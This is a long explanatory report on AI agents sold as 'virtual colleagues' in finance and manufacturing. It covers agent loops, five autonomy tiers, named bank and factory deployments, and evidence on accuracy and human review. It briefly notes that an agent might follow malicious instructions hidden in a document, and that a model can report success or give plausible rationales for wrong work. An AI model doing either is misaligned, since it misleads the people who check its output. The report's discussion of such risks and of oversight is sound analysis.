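# AI agents as virtual colleagues in finance and manufacturing: their work, their reliability and who answers for them

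## What an AI agent sold as a virtual colleague is

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) working in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again until it finishes the task. A virtual colleague is an AI agent that a firm presents as the holder of a job. Vendors and employers also say "digital employee", "digital worker" or "AI coworker". Usage is unsettled. Some banks in Singapore see their agents as sophisticated assistants and others see them as digital colleagues, according to The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?* In banks, these agents work on payments, credit files and compliance alerts. In industry, they mostly help people monitor equipment, find faults and improve processes.

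### One invoice through the loop

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers. Its firm has named it Heath Ledger and given it a job description. It would work in roughly the same way as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose workings Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

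Suppose an invoice arrives in the agent's inbox. The harness (the software around the model) assembles a prompt from the standing instructions for the job, a list of the tools the model may call, and the text of the invoice. The model can reply with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it might write a short plan (find the purchase order, compare the prices, prepare the file for approval) and then request a search of the purchasing system. The harness, not the model, runs the search and appends the result to the prompt.

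If the purchase order shows a lower price than the invoice, the model receives everything so far plus this discrepancy, and requests a search for a later price change. The search finds none. The model drafts a memo recommending that the firm hold the invoice, and requests a tool call that sends the memo to the budget owner. Its next message contains no tool call, so the loop stops. The agent cannot release the payment until a human manager signs off.

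The agent's plan is only text. In Codex, the model calls a planning tool to update its list of steps, and the list helps because the model takes it as input on later passes. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the work is right, so somebody still has to check whether a final message reporting success is true.

The harness can also stop the agent. The AI company Anthropic explains in its documentation, *How the agent loop works*, that developers can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, and that neither has a limit by default. In its example, an agent told to fix failing software tests runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports. A cap of two rounds would have stopped the agent after it found the problem but before it edited the file.

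### The parts, and why the whole deployment matters

An agent's tools determine what it can affect, and the harness controls which tool requests go through. Anthropic notes that when the harness denies a request, the model receives the rejection as another result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The same limits may not apply to every tool. The Codex sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Bolin points out that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

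An agent's memory differs from a human colleague's. Codex resends the whole conversation to the model at every step because the model processes each request independently. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called the context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may reach it. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version, and the agent loses any omitted detail unless it looks it up again. Some products also save material from past work and use it in later tasks.

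The last component is the agent's credentials, the logins and access rights under which it acts. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft out for comment, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. They therefore assess each deployment, meaning a particular combination of model version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner at a stated time. On that view, a firm that swaps the model or adds a tool has a new deployment to assess, even if the agent's name and job title in the staff directory stay the same.

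### Chatbots, scripts and machine controllers

A plain chatbot has no tools. It can give a customer the wrong account number, but a person still has to type the number in. Many products now combine chat with tools, so a product's list of tools and credentials is a better guide to what it can do than its interface.

Scripted office automation has been able to act for years. Its common form, robotic process automation, replays a fixed series of clicks and entries. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a vendor's account of its customer BNY, a New York bank, describes payment bots that staff had to script through every screen. By this account, the bots took so much upkeep that people were in effect doing two jobs. BNY's newer payments agent can work out which of several places called York an address means, which nobody could sensibly script case by case. That flexibility makes an agent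 less predictable than a script, whose paths a tester can list. The agent's path depends on text that the model generates as it goes, so the same input may lead to a different path tomorrow.

Predictability is especially important in a factory, where engineers need to know in advance what a controller will do and how fast. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs a conveyor or a press, reads its sensors, computes its outputs from a fixed program and repeats, often many times a second. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, name determinism, safety and real-time response among the demands of industrial work. The most common limitations in the research they surveyed include invented or unstable output and slow responses, which conflict with those demands. Nominacher and Allgood, in *AI Agents at work*,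 leave assembly lines and conveyors largely to traditional automation and recommend agents where the task keeps changing, though they add that manufacturing is adopting agents quickly. Nominacher co-runs Celonis, a software company with an interest in selling to users of agents, which makes the concession about assembly lines somewhat more credible.

Industry used the word "agent" long before language models existed. For decades engineers have built rule-based agents that, for instance, negotiate under a fixed protocol over which machine takes the next job. Henkel and colleagues compared 88 publications on agents built with language models with an earlier review of the older kind. Evidence of interaction with people was 37 percentage points more common in the newer publications, and evidence of negotiation was 39 points less common. The new agents mostly assist, monitor and optimise. Three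 quarters of the publications described prototypes or early validation, and only 9.1% offered evidence close to real deployment. Firms do not publish everything they run, so the true share in use may be higher.

### What the colleague label adds

Axios (2025) reported in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* that BNY's virtual colleagues have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, and that one of them may consist of several agents. Microsoft adds an avatar and an employee number. Sellers encourage companies to treat agents like employees. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One* recommends job descriptions and performance targets, and OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents, promising that teams could use it to "hire AI coworkers".

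Some of the practices that treat an agent like an employee are useful. Giving the agent its own login lets a bank restrict what it can open and trace what it did. A supervisor's job includes reading the agent's output, and a good job description states the scope of its work. BNY bases its performance review on a dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and reviewers' decisions, which any sensible operator would want to monitor. But ordinary software can also have an owner, restricted access and a log. Wiles and colleagues note that an "AI employee" is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates directly, but the firm gives it a different formal role and different authority.

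Calling an AI agent a colleague does not give it legal personality, so it cannot be a party to a contract or a defendant in court. Nor does the label give it a professional licence or personal liability. Ordinary discipline does not work on an agent either. "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", one manager told Wiles and colleagues. A human clerk may lose a bonus after a bad review. The equivalent for an agent is a change to its instructions, tools or model, which people have to decide on and make.

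### Five tiers of autonomy

A job title also doesn't specify how much the agent does alone. One bank's "payments analyst" might draft notes, while another's changes records overnight. Hsu and colleagues propose five autonomy tiers, adapted in part from the levels engineers use for automated driving. They define each tier by what the agent does and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. The bank examples below are theirs. The factory examples are only illustrations, because the draft covers finance and leaves the details for other fields to experts in them.

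| Tier | What the agent does | What takes over | Bank example | Factory example (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nothing needs to; a person does the task | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes under their own name | Summarises vibration readings from a pump for an engineer |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, each on request | The person, throughout | Drafts one client email about a fee change, which the manager edits and sends | Drafts one work order, which a technician corrects and submits |
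| T2 | Carries out several steps; a person approves every material action | The person, throughout | Gathers credit and income data for a loan application and pauses before each entry into a system | Diagnoses a fault, finds spare parts and pauses before each reservation or schedule change |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trading alerts with reasons and escalates restricted securities or unknown patterns | Closes known nuisance alarms with reasons and escalates unfamiliar ones |
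| T4 | Acts within fixed limits with no approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under pre-set rules | Adjusts an oven's temperature within a fixed band and returns to the approved recipe if data fail |

The T4 bank example illustrates its tier, but it is a slightly awkward fit for a virtual colleague. It answers in milliseconds, so it is unlikely to be a language model working through a loop of tool calls.

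Hsu and colleagues assign a deployment's tier on evidence of what happens in practice. If a firm claims T2 but its logs show reviewers approving everything by reflex, they would class the deployment as T3. They also have a status, U, for a deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. Heath Ledger is hard to classify because it is allowed to schedule an invoice for the next payment run without asking anyone, but not to release the money. Whether that is T2 or T3 depends on whether scheduling counts as a material action, which the job title doesn't indicate.

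The tiers do not rank danger either. A T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that hands control to someone who has stopped paying attention. Risk also depends, separately from the tier, on what the agent can do. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data poses less risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

### Whether the label changes how people check the work

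The word "colleague" may lead people to expect a colleague's judgement. A human clerk who sees a strange invoice may well stop and ask, even if no procedure covers the case. A manager who expects the same from the AI agent Heath Ledger may check its work less. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) argues that calling an agent a teammate makes it less clear who answers for the work, because it treats a machine as if it had a human's personal stakes. It also argues that "tool" is misleading, since people start and direct a traditional tool, whereas an agent can take steps that nobody specifically requested.

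Wiles and colleagues tested the effect of calling AI an employee. They gave human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained planted errors. Some managers read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had. The final sample was 813 managers.

Across that whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisation chart, about 23% of those who took the initial survey. In that group, the AI-employee label cut review accuracy by about 16% compared with the tool label. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, and it fell from 0.44 to 0.37. Requests for a further review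 rose from 50% to 72%, even though the researchers penalised unnecessary ones. Managers also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

This evidence is only suggestive. The draft is preliminary, and if the 23% share held in the final sample, each label had only about sixty managers in the subgroup. Firms that put agents on their charts may also differ from other firms in relevant ways, although the researchers found no similar pattern when they split the sample by industry, company size or AI use. The descriptions differed in more than the label, since managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the software, while the others read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Familiarity alone probably does not explain the result, because the human Alex had also been there six months and accuracy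 did not drop for Alex's drafts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, reported that managers review less carefully once they think of an AI as a coworker. The March draft supports that only for the subgroup, a limit that Krass does report in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes, by contrast, that people paired with an AI take more responsibility for a bad outcome than people paired with a human. Its first study asked participants to imagine assessing loan applications with either an AI or a human. The two ideas are compatible, since this one compares an AI with a human and the other compares two descriptions of an AI. Wiles and colleagues' own estimates give the AIHR hypothesis some support in firms without agents on the chart, where managers took somewhat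 more of the accountability for ALEX-3's drafts than for Alex's. So the label's effect seems to depend on the workplace, and a firm cannot assume either that the label makes its reviewers careless or that it has no effect on them.

A bank that hires a payments clerk can rely on references, qualifications and the clerk's wish to keep the job. An AI agent has none of these in the usual sense, so a firm needs other evidence before it trusts one with a consequential task, such as releasing a payment or changing the temperature of a running furnace.

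## The work agents do in banks and wealth management

Banks already use agents for consequential work, but most of the agents they describe in public leave the decision to a person. For example, an agent might correct a payment that a person then approves, or carry out a trade that a person has chosen. Nearly all the information comes from the banks, their suppliers and reporters who have interviewed executives, so it is better evidence of what the agents do than of how well they do it. BNY, the New York bank with the "digital employees", has disclosed the most.

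### How many digital employees BNY has

BNY had dozens of digital employees in July 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *Digital employees*, and over 100 by October, according to Axios. Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, put the number at 134 in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) put it at roughly 140 by April. In March, however, an executive at BNY Pershing, the bank's arm for brokers and investment advisers, told a conference that BNY had deployed 160, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. The executive may have counted more loosely, or the bank may have retired some agents soon afterwards.

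The newest figure, about 400 AI agents at BNY in October 2026, is much higher but is probably a count of something else. It comes from ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Bloomberg report. Since one digital employee can combine several agents, both figures could be right. The 400 can't include every agent that staff have made for themselves, because 20,000 employees were already building agents in December 2025, according to a customer story by OpenAI (2025), one of the bank's suppliers. BNY also reported about 220 "AI solutions" in April 2026, a category that includes predictive analytics.

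BNY's count of digital employees is ambiguous. In July 2025 the bank had two designs, one for faults in code and one for payment instructions. It could run several copies of each, with every copy assigned to a single team. If the bank counts copies, 134 digital employees could be a handful of designs used by many teams, and a higher count might mean only that another team had received a copy. Picker and Shah report that Rachel Lewis, the head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees along with thousands of people.

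The bank confines each copy to one team for security. "That way no digital employee has broad access to information across the company," said Leigh-Ann Russell, its chief information officer. If a copy misreads its instructions, or follows malicious ones hidden in a document, it should be able to reach only that team's data. Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts* shows that Russell was talking to The Wall Street Journal, so several of that summer's reports on the agents' logins and managers probably draw on one interview. JPMorgan Chase was more hesitant at the time. Its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said that how much access to give an agent was an open question.

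BNY runs its agents on Eliza, an internal platform that connects models from several suppliers with the bank's data. Forrester, an analyst firm that spent months with the bank, reports in *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* that BNY launched Eliza in 2023, two years before the digital employees. Eliza applies the same permissions and security rules whichever model an agent uses. A data use board and a release board review new uses of AI, and a senior council handles the novel or high-impact ones. Ordinary employees can also build agents. At first they could not share them, but the bank later let certain teams share an agent with up to ten colleagues.

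### One payment repair

BNY's payments staff used to intervene manually thousands of times a day when a payment lacked a country code or had a malformed address or garbled routing field. In spring 2025, Lewis's team and the bank's engineers built a digital employee to take over one part of this work, as Microsoft describes in its case study.

Suppose a cross-border payment has a supplier's address in "York" and no usable country code. The agent reads the address and calls a mapping service to work out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment. The agent does all this without approval, and a human reviewer then decides whether to accept the correction. People had limited the agent to this narrow task much earlier, because a misrouted payment at BNY can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

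The reviewer is important because a serious mistake could look correct. If the agent picks South Africa for a supplier in Yorkshire, the payment will have a valid country code for the wrong country, and a format check would pass it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check the original address or another record of where the supplier is, not just the corrected field.

As described, the agent is at T2, because a person approves each correction. Lewis says validations that once took five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, but it is unclear whether that time includes the human review. If it does, the reviewer has only seconds for each payment and could start approving corrections without really checking them, which would make the deployment T3 in practice.

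Reviewers sent some of the agent's responses back. Microsoft says the responses weren't wrong and the reviewers were following habits from the old way of doing the job. If so, BNY can't treat its rejection rate as an error rate. To measure the error rate, someone would have to compare a sample of the agent's corrections, including ones reviewers had approved, with the right answers.

### Code repairs, client queries and a bond trade

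BNY's code-repair agent also prepares work for a person to approve. It finds a vulnerability, writes a patch and submits it to a manager. Another agent handles clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled, the agent gauges the urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply, which a human manager reviews. Microsoft reports that clients used to wait days for answers to such questions and now get them the same day. Both agents appear to be at T2. BNY's executives often say that digital employees work around the clock, but the payments agent's replies still need a human reviewer on duty.

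In November 2026, BNY tried using AI agents to negotiate the price of a US Treasury trade with a client, Microsoft's treasury department, as The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reported. Each side used its own agent, and Microsoft gave its agent the limits of an acceptable deal. BNY's software controlled which agents could take part and what they could do, and people approved the trade after the agents had agreed. The software also records the messages, control checks and human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*.

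This was also T2, and only a proof of concept. The bank would need many trades, including some in a bad market, to find out whether such agents get good prices. It may also have trouble finding counterparties. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 47% of chief financial officers would give agents no access to treasury management, and 32% were highly interested in using them there.

### Financial advice

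At the Swiss bank UBS, agents send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day. An adviser might learn from one that a client's annuity is about to mature and that the client will need to reinvest the money. Richard James, the bank's head of AI product, told Anand and Bautzer of Reuters in July 2026 that the agents draw on records of meetings, accounts and emails. The alerts alone are T0, because advisers are free to ignore them.

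UBS's agents can also place trades and complete transfers once an adviser and a client have decided on a transaction. This is T2 if the adviser approves the exact order. It is a higher tier if the adviser and client agree only on the general idea, such as moving the money from a matured annuity into bonds, and the agent chooses the amounts and timing. James's description fits either case.

Morgan Stanley's agents help advisers analyse investments and build portfolios, and the bank was preparing them to send advisers reminders and recommendations. Koren Maranca, who heads AI for its wealth-management business, told Anand and Bautzer that by the end of the summer the bank would start testing digital assistants that could interact directly with clients at any hour. As of early December 2026, Morgan Stanley does not appear to have said whether the test began, so the assistants are best treated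 as a plan.

Maranca promised that people would always supervise the agents and that they would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. These promises don't determine the agents' tier. If a client writes at three in the morning, a member of staff could approve the reply, or the assistant could send it without approval. An assistant that sends its own replies is at T3 or T4 for that task, even if it can't buy shares. A wrong answer about a withdrawal penalty could still cost the client money.

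Morgan Stanley is also opening the systems it runs for employee share plans to corporate clients' own AI agents, which will pull data from them directly (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). The bank can control what those agents can access, but it doesn't choose their models or instructions. Most banks still block outside agents from authorising transactions, according to Reuters' *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*.

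Vince Lumia, another Morgan Stanley executive, goes much further and thinks AI may let advisers triple the number of clients they serve (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). Larry Restieri, who runs Hightower Advisors, told the March conference that AI had made advisers more productive but had not changed their relationship with clients much.

### Accounting, client checks and credit

Goldman Sachs is developing agents with Anthropic to account for trades and transactions and to vet and onboard new clients. The two firms had been collaborating for six months by February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, compared the agents to "a digital co-worker" and was surprised at how well Anthropic's model, Claude, handled accounting and compliance. His surprise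 is weak evidence of how well it performs. Goldman has not made clear which steps a person will approve, so the agents' tier is unknown.

Barclays uses Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). "Process" could mean sorting the emails or answering them, and answering them is much riskier for a bank.

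Accounts of DBS, a Singaporean bank, are more general. The Business Times reports that DBS and two local rivals are redesigning wealth advice, client onboarding, identity checks, compliance and operations around agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) adds that DBS turned its best bankers' know-how into software. Readers can't tell from descriptions like these which tier an agent that assesses credit belongs to, which matters a great deal to a borrower. A loan officer still makes the decision if the agent only assembles the file, but applicants may have nobody to ask for a reason if the agent turns them down by itself.

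Banco Santander first uses a large model to check that an application meets its quality standard, then moves proven work to cheaper models. This helped cut the cost of running each loan approval process from about €5 to €0.03, according to Bloomberg's *How Soaring AI Bills Are Vexing Wall Street Executives*. Judging the saving also requires knowing how often the cheaper model reaches a different decision.

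The tiers in this table are inferences from the public descriptions. The banks did not assign them.

| Deployment | Task | Apparent tier | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY, payment repair | Corrects addresses and country codes; a person reviews each payment | T2, if the review is genuine | BNY's Lewis, in Microsoft's case study |
| BNY, code repair | Finds a flaw and writes a patch; a manager approves it | T2 | BNY's Russell, via HR Grapevine |
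| BNY, payment queries | Gathers records and drafts a reply; a manager reviews it | T2 | Microsoft |
| BNY and Microsoft, Treasury trade | Negotiates within set limits; people approve the trade | T2, in a pilot | BNY's head of markets, via The Business Times |
| UBS, alerts | Tells advisers when a client may need to act | T0 | UBS's James, via Anand and Bautzer |
| UBS, trades and transfers | Carries out what adviser and client have decided | T2, if the adviser approves the exact order | UBS's James, via Anand and Bautzer |
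| Morgan Stanley, client assistants | Would interact with clients at any hour | Unknown; a plan | Morgan Stanley's Maranca, via Anand and Bautzer |
| Goldman Sachs | Trade accounting, client vetting and onboarding | Unknown; in development | Goldman's Argenti, via InvestmentNews |
| DBS | Onboarding, compliance, operations and other work | Unknown | The Business Times |

### How many banks use agents

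KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found in a June 2026 survey that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, Almazora reports. A pilot can be very small, so this doesn't mean that half of banks rely on agents. In an undated American Banker survey, 18% of bankers said their bank was "actively deploying" agentic AI and another 33% said it was testing the technology in pilots, according to EMARKETER's *BNY partners with Google Cloud on AI agents*. Those shares also total 51%, but probably by coincidence, since KPMG's figure covers pilots alone.

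Other surveys cover AI in general, so their higher numbers don't measure the use of agents. Three quarters of banks were using some form of AI, according to Bank of England research that Computer Weekly cited in 2025. The Daily Upside quotes a finding that 87% of financial advisers either use AI tools or plan to. In 2025, 56% of advisers in private banks reported using AI, compared with 29% in retail banks and bank trust departments, according to figures from the research firm Cerulli Associates published in InvestmentNews.

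Costs may slow the spread of agents in banks. Providers of language models charge by the token, a fragment of text, and agents use many tokens because they work in long loops and send messages to one another. The consulting firm McKinsey told Reuters in November 2026 that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, and that banks were becoming choosier about where to deploy agents.

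### Time saved and errors made

Most of the published results are about speed. BNY reported in April 2026 that AI had made client onboarding more than 20% faster and the writing of account plans 60% faster. According to OpenAI's customer story about the bank, a contract-review assistant cut legal review from four hours to one, across more than 3,000 supplier agreements a year. If that holds for every agreement, the bank, which employs about 48,000 people, saves roughly 9,000 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time employees.

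Some of the largest reported gains are forecasts. The financial-software company FIS and Amalgamated Bank project that their agent, which runs on Claude, will cut the time to investigate a possible money-laundering case by about 98%. According to McKinsey, as reported by Infobae, an unnamed US bank cut manual work in one kind of review by 40% to 50% but had not yet reached its target of cutting approval times by 25%.

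UBS claims that AI lets its advisers spend 70% of their time talking with clients, but without knowing the share before AI, nobody can calculate how much time the agents have saved. BNY's best-known result is a drop of nearly 80% in open payment investigations. PYMNTS repeated this figure in October 2026, but its article drew on Microsoft's case study and so adds no independent support. The smaller backlog also doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, because a hasty wrong answer also closes an investigation unless the client complains.

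BNY's finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, prefers to judge AI by outcomes rather than by how much the bank uses it. Revenue per employee rose from $338,000 in 2022 to $401,000 in 2025, according to *BNY skipped the 'tokenmaxxing' craze. Here's what AI metrics it tracks instead* (Estrada, 2026). But BNY built its first digital employee for payments only in 2025, and interest rates and market prices also affect the bank's revenue. Estrada also reports that AI reviews roughly 70% of restricted-party screening, which checks that payments don't involve anyone the bank is barred from dealing with. That figure measures how much the bank uses AI. A regulator would care more about how many forbidden payments got through, and clients about how many legitimate ones the bank held up.

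BNY does not appear to have published an error rate for any of its digital employees, nor do UBS, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs or DBS for the agents described here. BNY could probably calculate one by checking a sample of past cases. Its head of applied AI, Michael Demissie, told Forrester that the bank can audit every action a digital employee takes and that it logs the rationale. The logged rationale is less useful for this than the action, because a model can generate a plausible reason for a wrong correction.

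JPMorgan has released some performance figures, but they are hard to interpret. In July 2026 its researchers described eight agents that shift money between stocks, bonds and other assets as the economy changes. In tests on about two decades of past data, all eight had better risk-adjusted returns than a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, Almazora reports. A language model may do well in such a test partly because its training data covers the crashes and recoveries of those decades, an advantage it would not have in future markets.

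The bank's other figure is for routine processing: a June 2026 headline in FinAi News credited a JPMorgan "AI robot" with 99% accuracy on cheques and documents. Whether that is good depends on the volume and on what counts as one item. BNY processes more than 500,000 cheque images a day. At that volume, 99% accuracy per cheque would mean errors on about 5,000 cheques a day. If the 99% applied to each field instead, the number could be several times higher, since a cheque has a payee, an amount, a date and an account number. The harm would depend on how many mistakes someone caught before the money moved.

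## The work agents do in factories and industrial plants

Industrial firms mostly use language-model agents to read data about machines and write drafts for people to approve. These are often work orders, which send a technician to inspect or repair something. The clearest published case of an agent changing the settings of running equipment by itself comes from a Saudi gas plant, but that agent uses a different kind of AI.

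### The layers of industrial software

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort a plant's computers into levels numbered 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes how AI fits into these levels. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart.

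| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies readings for training models |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers, which run single machines or processes | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one line or process | Predictive models that warn of early signs of a fault |
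| 3 | Site-wide systems that manage production and store past readings | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems, such as planning and purchasing | Language models and agents that support business processes |

The agencies place language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data copied out of the OT network. At lower levels they expect predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a value or flag an unusual one. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because such models can invent plausible but false information.

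An agent's output can reach lower levels than the agent itself. For example, an agent on an engineer's computer can write the program that a controller at level 1 runs for years. To judge the risk, a firm has to know where the output goes and who checks it on the way.

### From a chiller alert to a work order

IBM's CodeReAct is an unusually well-documented industrial agent. *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes how it turns equipment alerts into work orders at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York. The agent looks after cooling and other building equipment, not a production line. The site has 11 chillers (large refrigeration machines), 164 air-handling units and 124 air conditioners for computer rooms.

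In CodeReAct's worked example, an alert warns that the temperature difference in a chiller's cooling loop is too low, even though the chiller is carrying an unusually heavy load. The agent receives the alert with a request to suggest a repair. Its standing instructions describe the site's data and the analysis functions it may call. The model writes a short Python program to examine the sensor readings, other software runs the program, and the model reads the result. It finds anomalies in the readings, infers the most likely fault and recommends a work order. The recommendation goes to the site's maintenance-management system, where a person reviews it and, if they approve, a technician does the work. This makes CodeReAct a T2 deployment, like BNY's payment-repair agent.

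The agent depends on earlier work on the records. Technicians had described past jobs in free text, often incomplete and full of jargon, so nobody could easily count how often a fault recurred. The researchers used a language model and an international standard to produce 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the old work orders with them.

### How well CodeReAct did

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 36 queries about chillers. Some required only retrieving a year's repairs, while others required picking out the alerts that mattered or predicting the next job. In the basic set-up, the agent completed 72% of the queries with Granite, a small IBM model, and 56% with Mistral-Large. Most failures were programming mistakes, such as syntax errors and missing variables, or loops in which the agent repeated itself. Newer models write much better code, so the same design would probably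 score higher today.

The agent completed more tasks when it could try again after a failure. Before each new attempt, a second model reviewed what the agent had done, and the system added the review to the agent's instructions. The researchers report that this improved task completion by up to 20%, but they don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. In one set of runs with Granite, completed queries rose from 24 to 29 when the agent could take five rounds instead of one. That is a gain of 14 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms, so the reported 20% seems more likely to be a relative increase.

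The researchers also removed the step in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. Completed queries fell from 24 to 12 with one round and from 29 to 20 with five.

A language model judged whether each task was "completed", and the researchers then checked that the successful attempts had called the right functions with suitable inputs. This is decent evidence that the agent ran the right analysis, but it doesn't establish that the chiller needed the recommended repair. A technician would have to open the chiller to find that out.

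CodeReAct's forecasts of future work orders look weak. It calls a simple statistical model that predicts the next type of work order from the current one. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, report that the model's top prediction was right 29.4% of the time for one chiller and 65.4% for another. But 68.3% of the second chiller's work orders were for routine maintenance, so a planner who guessed "routine maintenance" every time would have done about as well. Guessing the most common type every time would also have done about as well for the first chiller, where that type made up 30.4% of work orders. The forecasting function is at fault, not the language model, but an agent that presents such a forecast in fluent prose may make it look better than it is.

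Site engineers also reported 25% to 40% faster diagnosis in production and fewer unplanned outages. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they obtained these figures, so they are best read as users' impressions. People at the site wanted longer validation and a comparison with simpler tools. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests agents more broadly on this kind of work.

Results from a data centre may not carry over to a production line, because a maintenance agent in a factory also has to fit repairs around customers' orders and changeovers between products.

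### Five industrial roles

Vendors offer agents for many more jobs than CodeReAct does. The table shows the usual division of labour, mainly as the vendors describe it.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance diagnosis | Sensor readings, alerts, repair history | A likely fault and a draft work order | A planner approves it and a technician does the repair |
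| Production scheduling | Orders, line speeds, downtime, staffing | A revised schedule | Usually a planner approves it and the production system applies it |
| Quality investigation | Complaints, scrap figures, machine and material records | A likely cause | Engineers decide on a fix |
| Purchasing of parts | Repair plans, parts lists, delivery data | A list of parts or a warning about a delivery | Staff decide what to order |
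| Writing control code | An engineer's request and the existing project | A controller program or operator's screen | An engineer reviews it and a controller runs it |

Augury, which sells machine-monitoring systems, offers a maintenance-diagnosis agent that works much like CodeReAct. According to Augury's *Role-Based AI Agents for Manufacturing*, the agent reads vibration, temperature and other signals, identifies a likely fault and drafts a work order with parts and safety notes. A planner or engineer reviews the draft.

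Some designs skip the approval. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a business agent that creates an emergency maintenance order whenever equipment crosses a threshold. A mistaken order would usually lead only to a wasted visit, because a technician still looks at the machine first. But a fixed threshold hardly needs a language model, since ordinary software can create an order when a number gets too high.

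Scheduling agents get the boldest descriptions. Norbert Jung runs Bosch Connected Industry, which makes software for factories, including Bosch's own. In *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, Jung (2025) writes that a scheduling agent can "reshuffle shifts, reassign workers, and communicate updates in real time", and compares agents to a digital colleague. He also promises that operators stay in control and that agents defer to people when their confidence is low. That sounds like T3, but it leaves open whether a supervisor agrees to each shift change, which the affected workers would want to know.

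Dassault Systèmes' *AI Agents in Manufacturing* has a similar tension. The French software company offers "autonomous rescheduling" but also recommends that agents be "assistive first". It calls its agents virtual companions and describes them as "workers on par with humans". Augury is more consistent, since its scheduling agent sends proposed changes to planners for approval.

Henkel and colleagues consider conventional algorithms better than language models for well-defined calculations such as scheduling. A sensible scheduling agent would probably collect the facts about a late delivery or a broken machine, pass them to conventional scheduling software and explain the result. Researchers are still exploring a larger role for the models. Korth (2026) describes a system in which several agents define a scheduling problem, generate solutions and evaluate them in a loop.

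The Chinese manufacturer CIMC already uses an AI agent to plan real production orders, according to the University of Hong Kong. The agent receives engineering drawings and parts lists, works out which parts need bending, milling or drilling, and drafts a route through the factory with workstations and estimated labour hours. Team leaders, who used to do all this by hand, now check the draft, adjust it and release it to production.

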